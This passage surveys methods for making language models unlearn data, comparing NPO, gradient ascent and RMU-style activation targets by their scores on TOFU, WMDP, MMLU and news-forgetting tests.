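Zhang and colleagues proved that NPO moves toward collapse exponentially more slowly than gradient ascent. On TOFU, a test built from biographies of 200 invented authors, NPO was the first method to give reasonable results when half of the data had to be forgotten, while earlier methods already struggled with a tenth.

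They suspect that some divergence is unavoidable in unlearning, but their own ideal implies a finite target. That ideal is a model retrained without the unwanted text, which would give that text a small but nonzero probability. On a four-option question about something it had never learned, the retrained model would give each option about 25%. A model trained to avoid the right option still contains information about which option is right. Nobody can calculate the correct target exactly without retraining.

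Li and colleagues' method works on activations instead of output probabilities. A later form, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), draws the activations on hazardous text towards one fixed random vector. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) writes this vector as $c\,u$, where $u$ is a random direction and $c$ sets the length. The forgetting loss is then

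$$\lVert a-c\,u\rVert^2$$

where $a$ is the activation. This is a two-sided target. A second term keeps activations on harmless text near their original values. Because activations differ in size, a variant called Adaptive RMU makes the target's length proportional to that of the original activation.

Targets of this kind can work well on the benchmark. In *Beyond Forgetting* (2026), steering activations towards a random vector left the chat model Zephyr-7B with 25.6% on WMDP, almost exactly chance, and 55.9% on MMLU. Training may not be necessary. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) redirected the same model's activations while it was running, without changing its weights. The model's score on the cybersecurity questions fell from 43.1% to 26.5%, and its MMLU score only from 58.9% to 58.1%.

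A recent comparison of gradient ascent and NPO also favours NPO, whose loss has a floor. *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (2026) tested methods for forgetting news articles and averaged their scores over six criteria. Gradient ascent scored 0.56 to 0.59, depending on the extra term used to protect other abilities, and NPO scored 0.63 to 0.64. A newer method, RapidUn, reached 0.70. These results are for news text, so we can't compare them directly with the WMDP scores for activation targets.

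Even complete removal has a drawback, whichever loss is used. Li and colleagues point out that much of this knowledge, especially in cybersecurity, helps defenders as well as attackers. They suggest giving most users the unlearned model and keeping the original for approved researchers.
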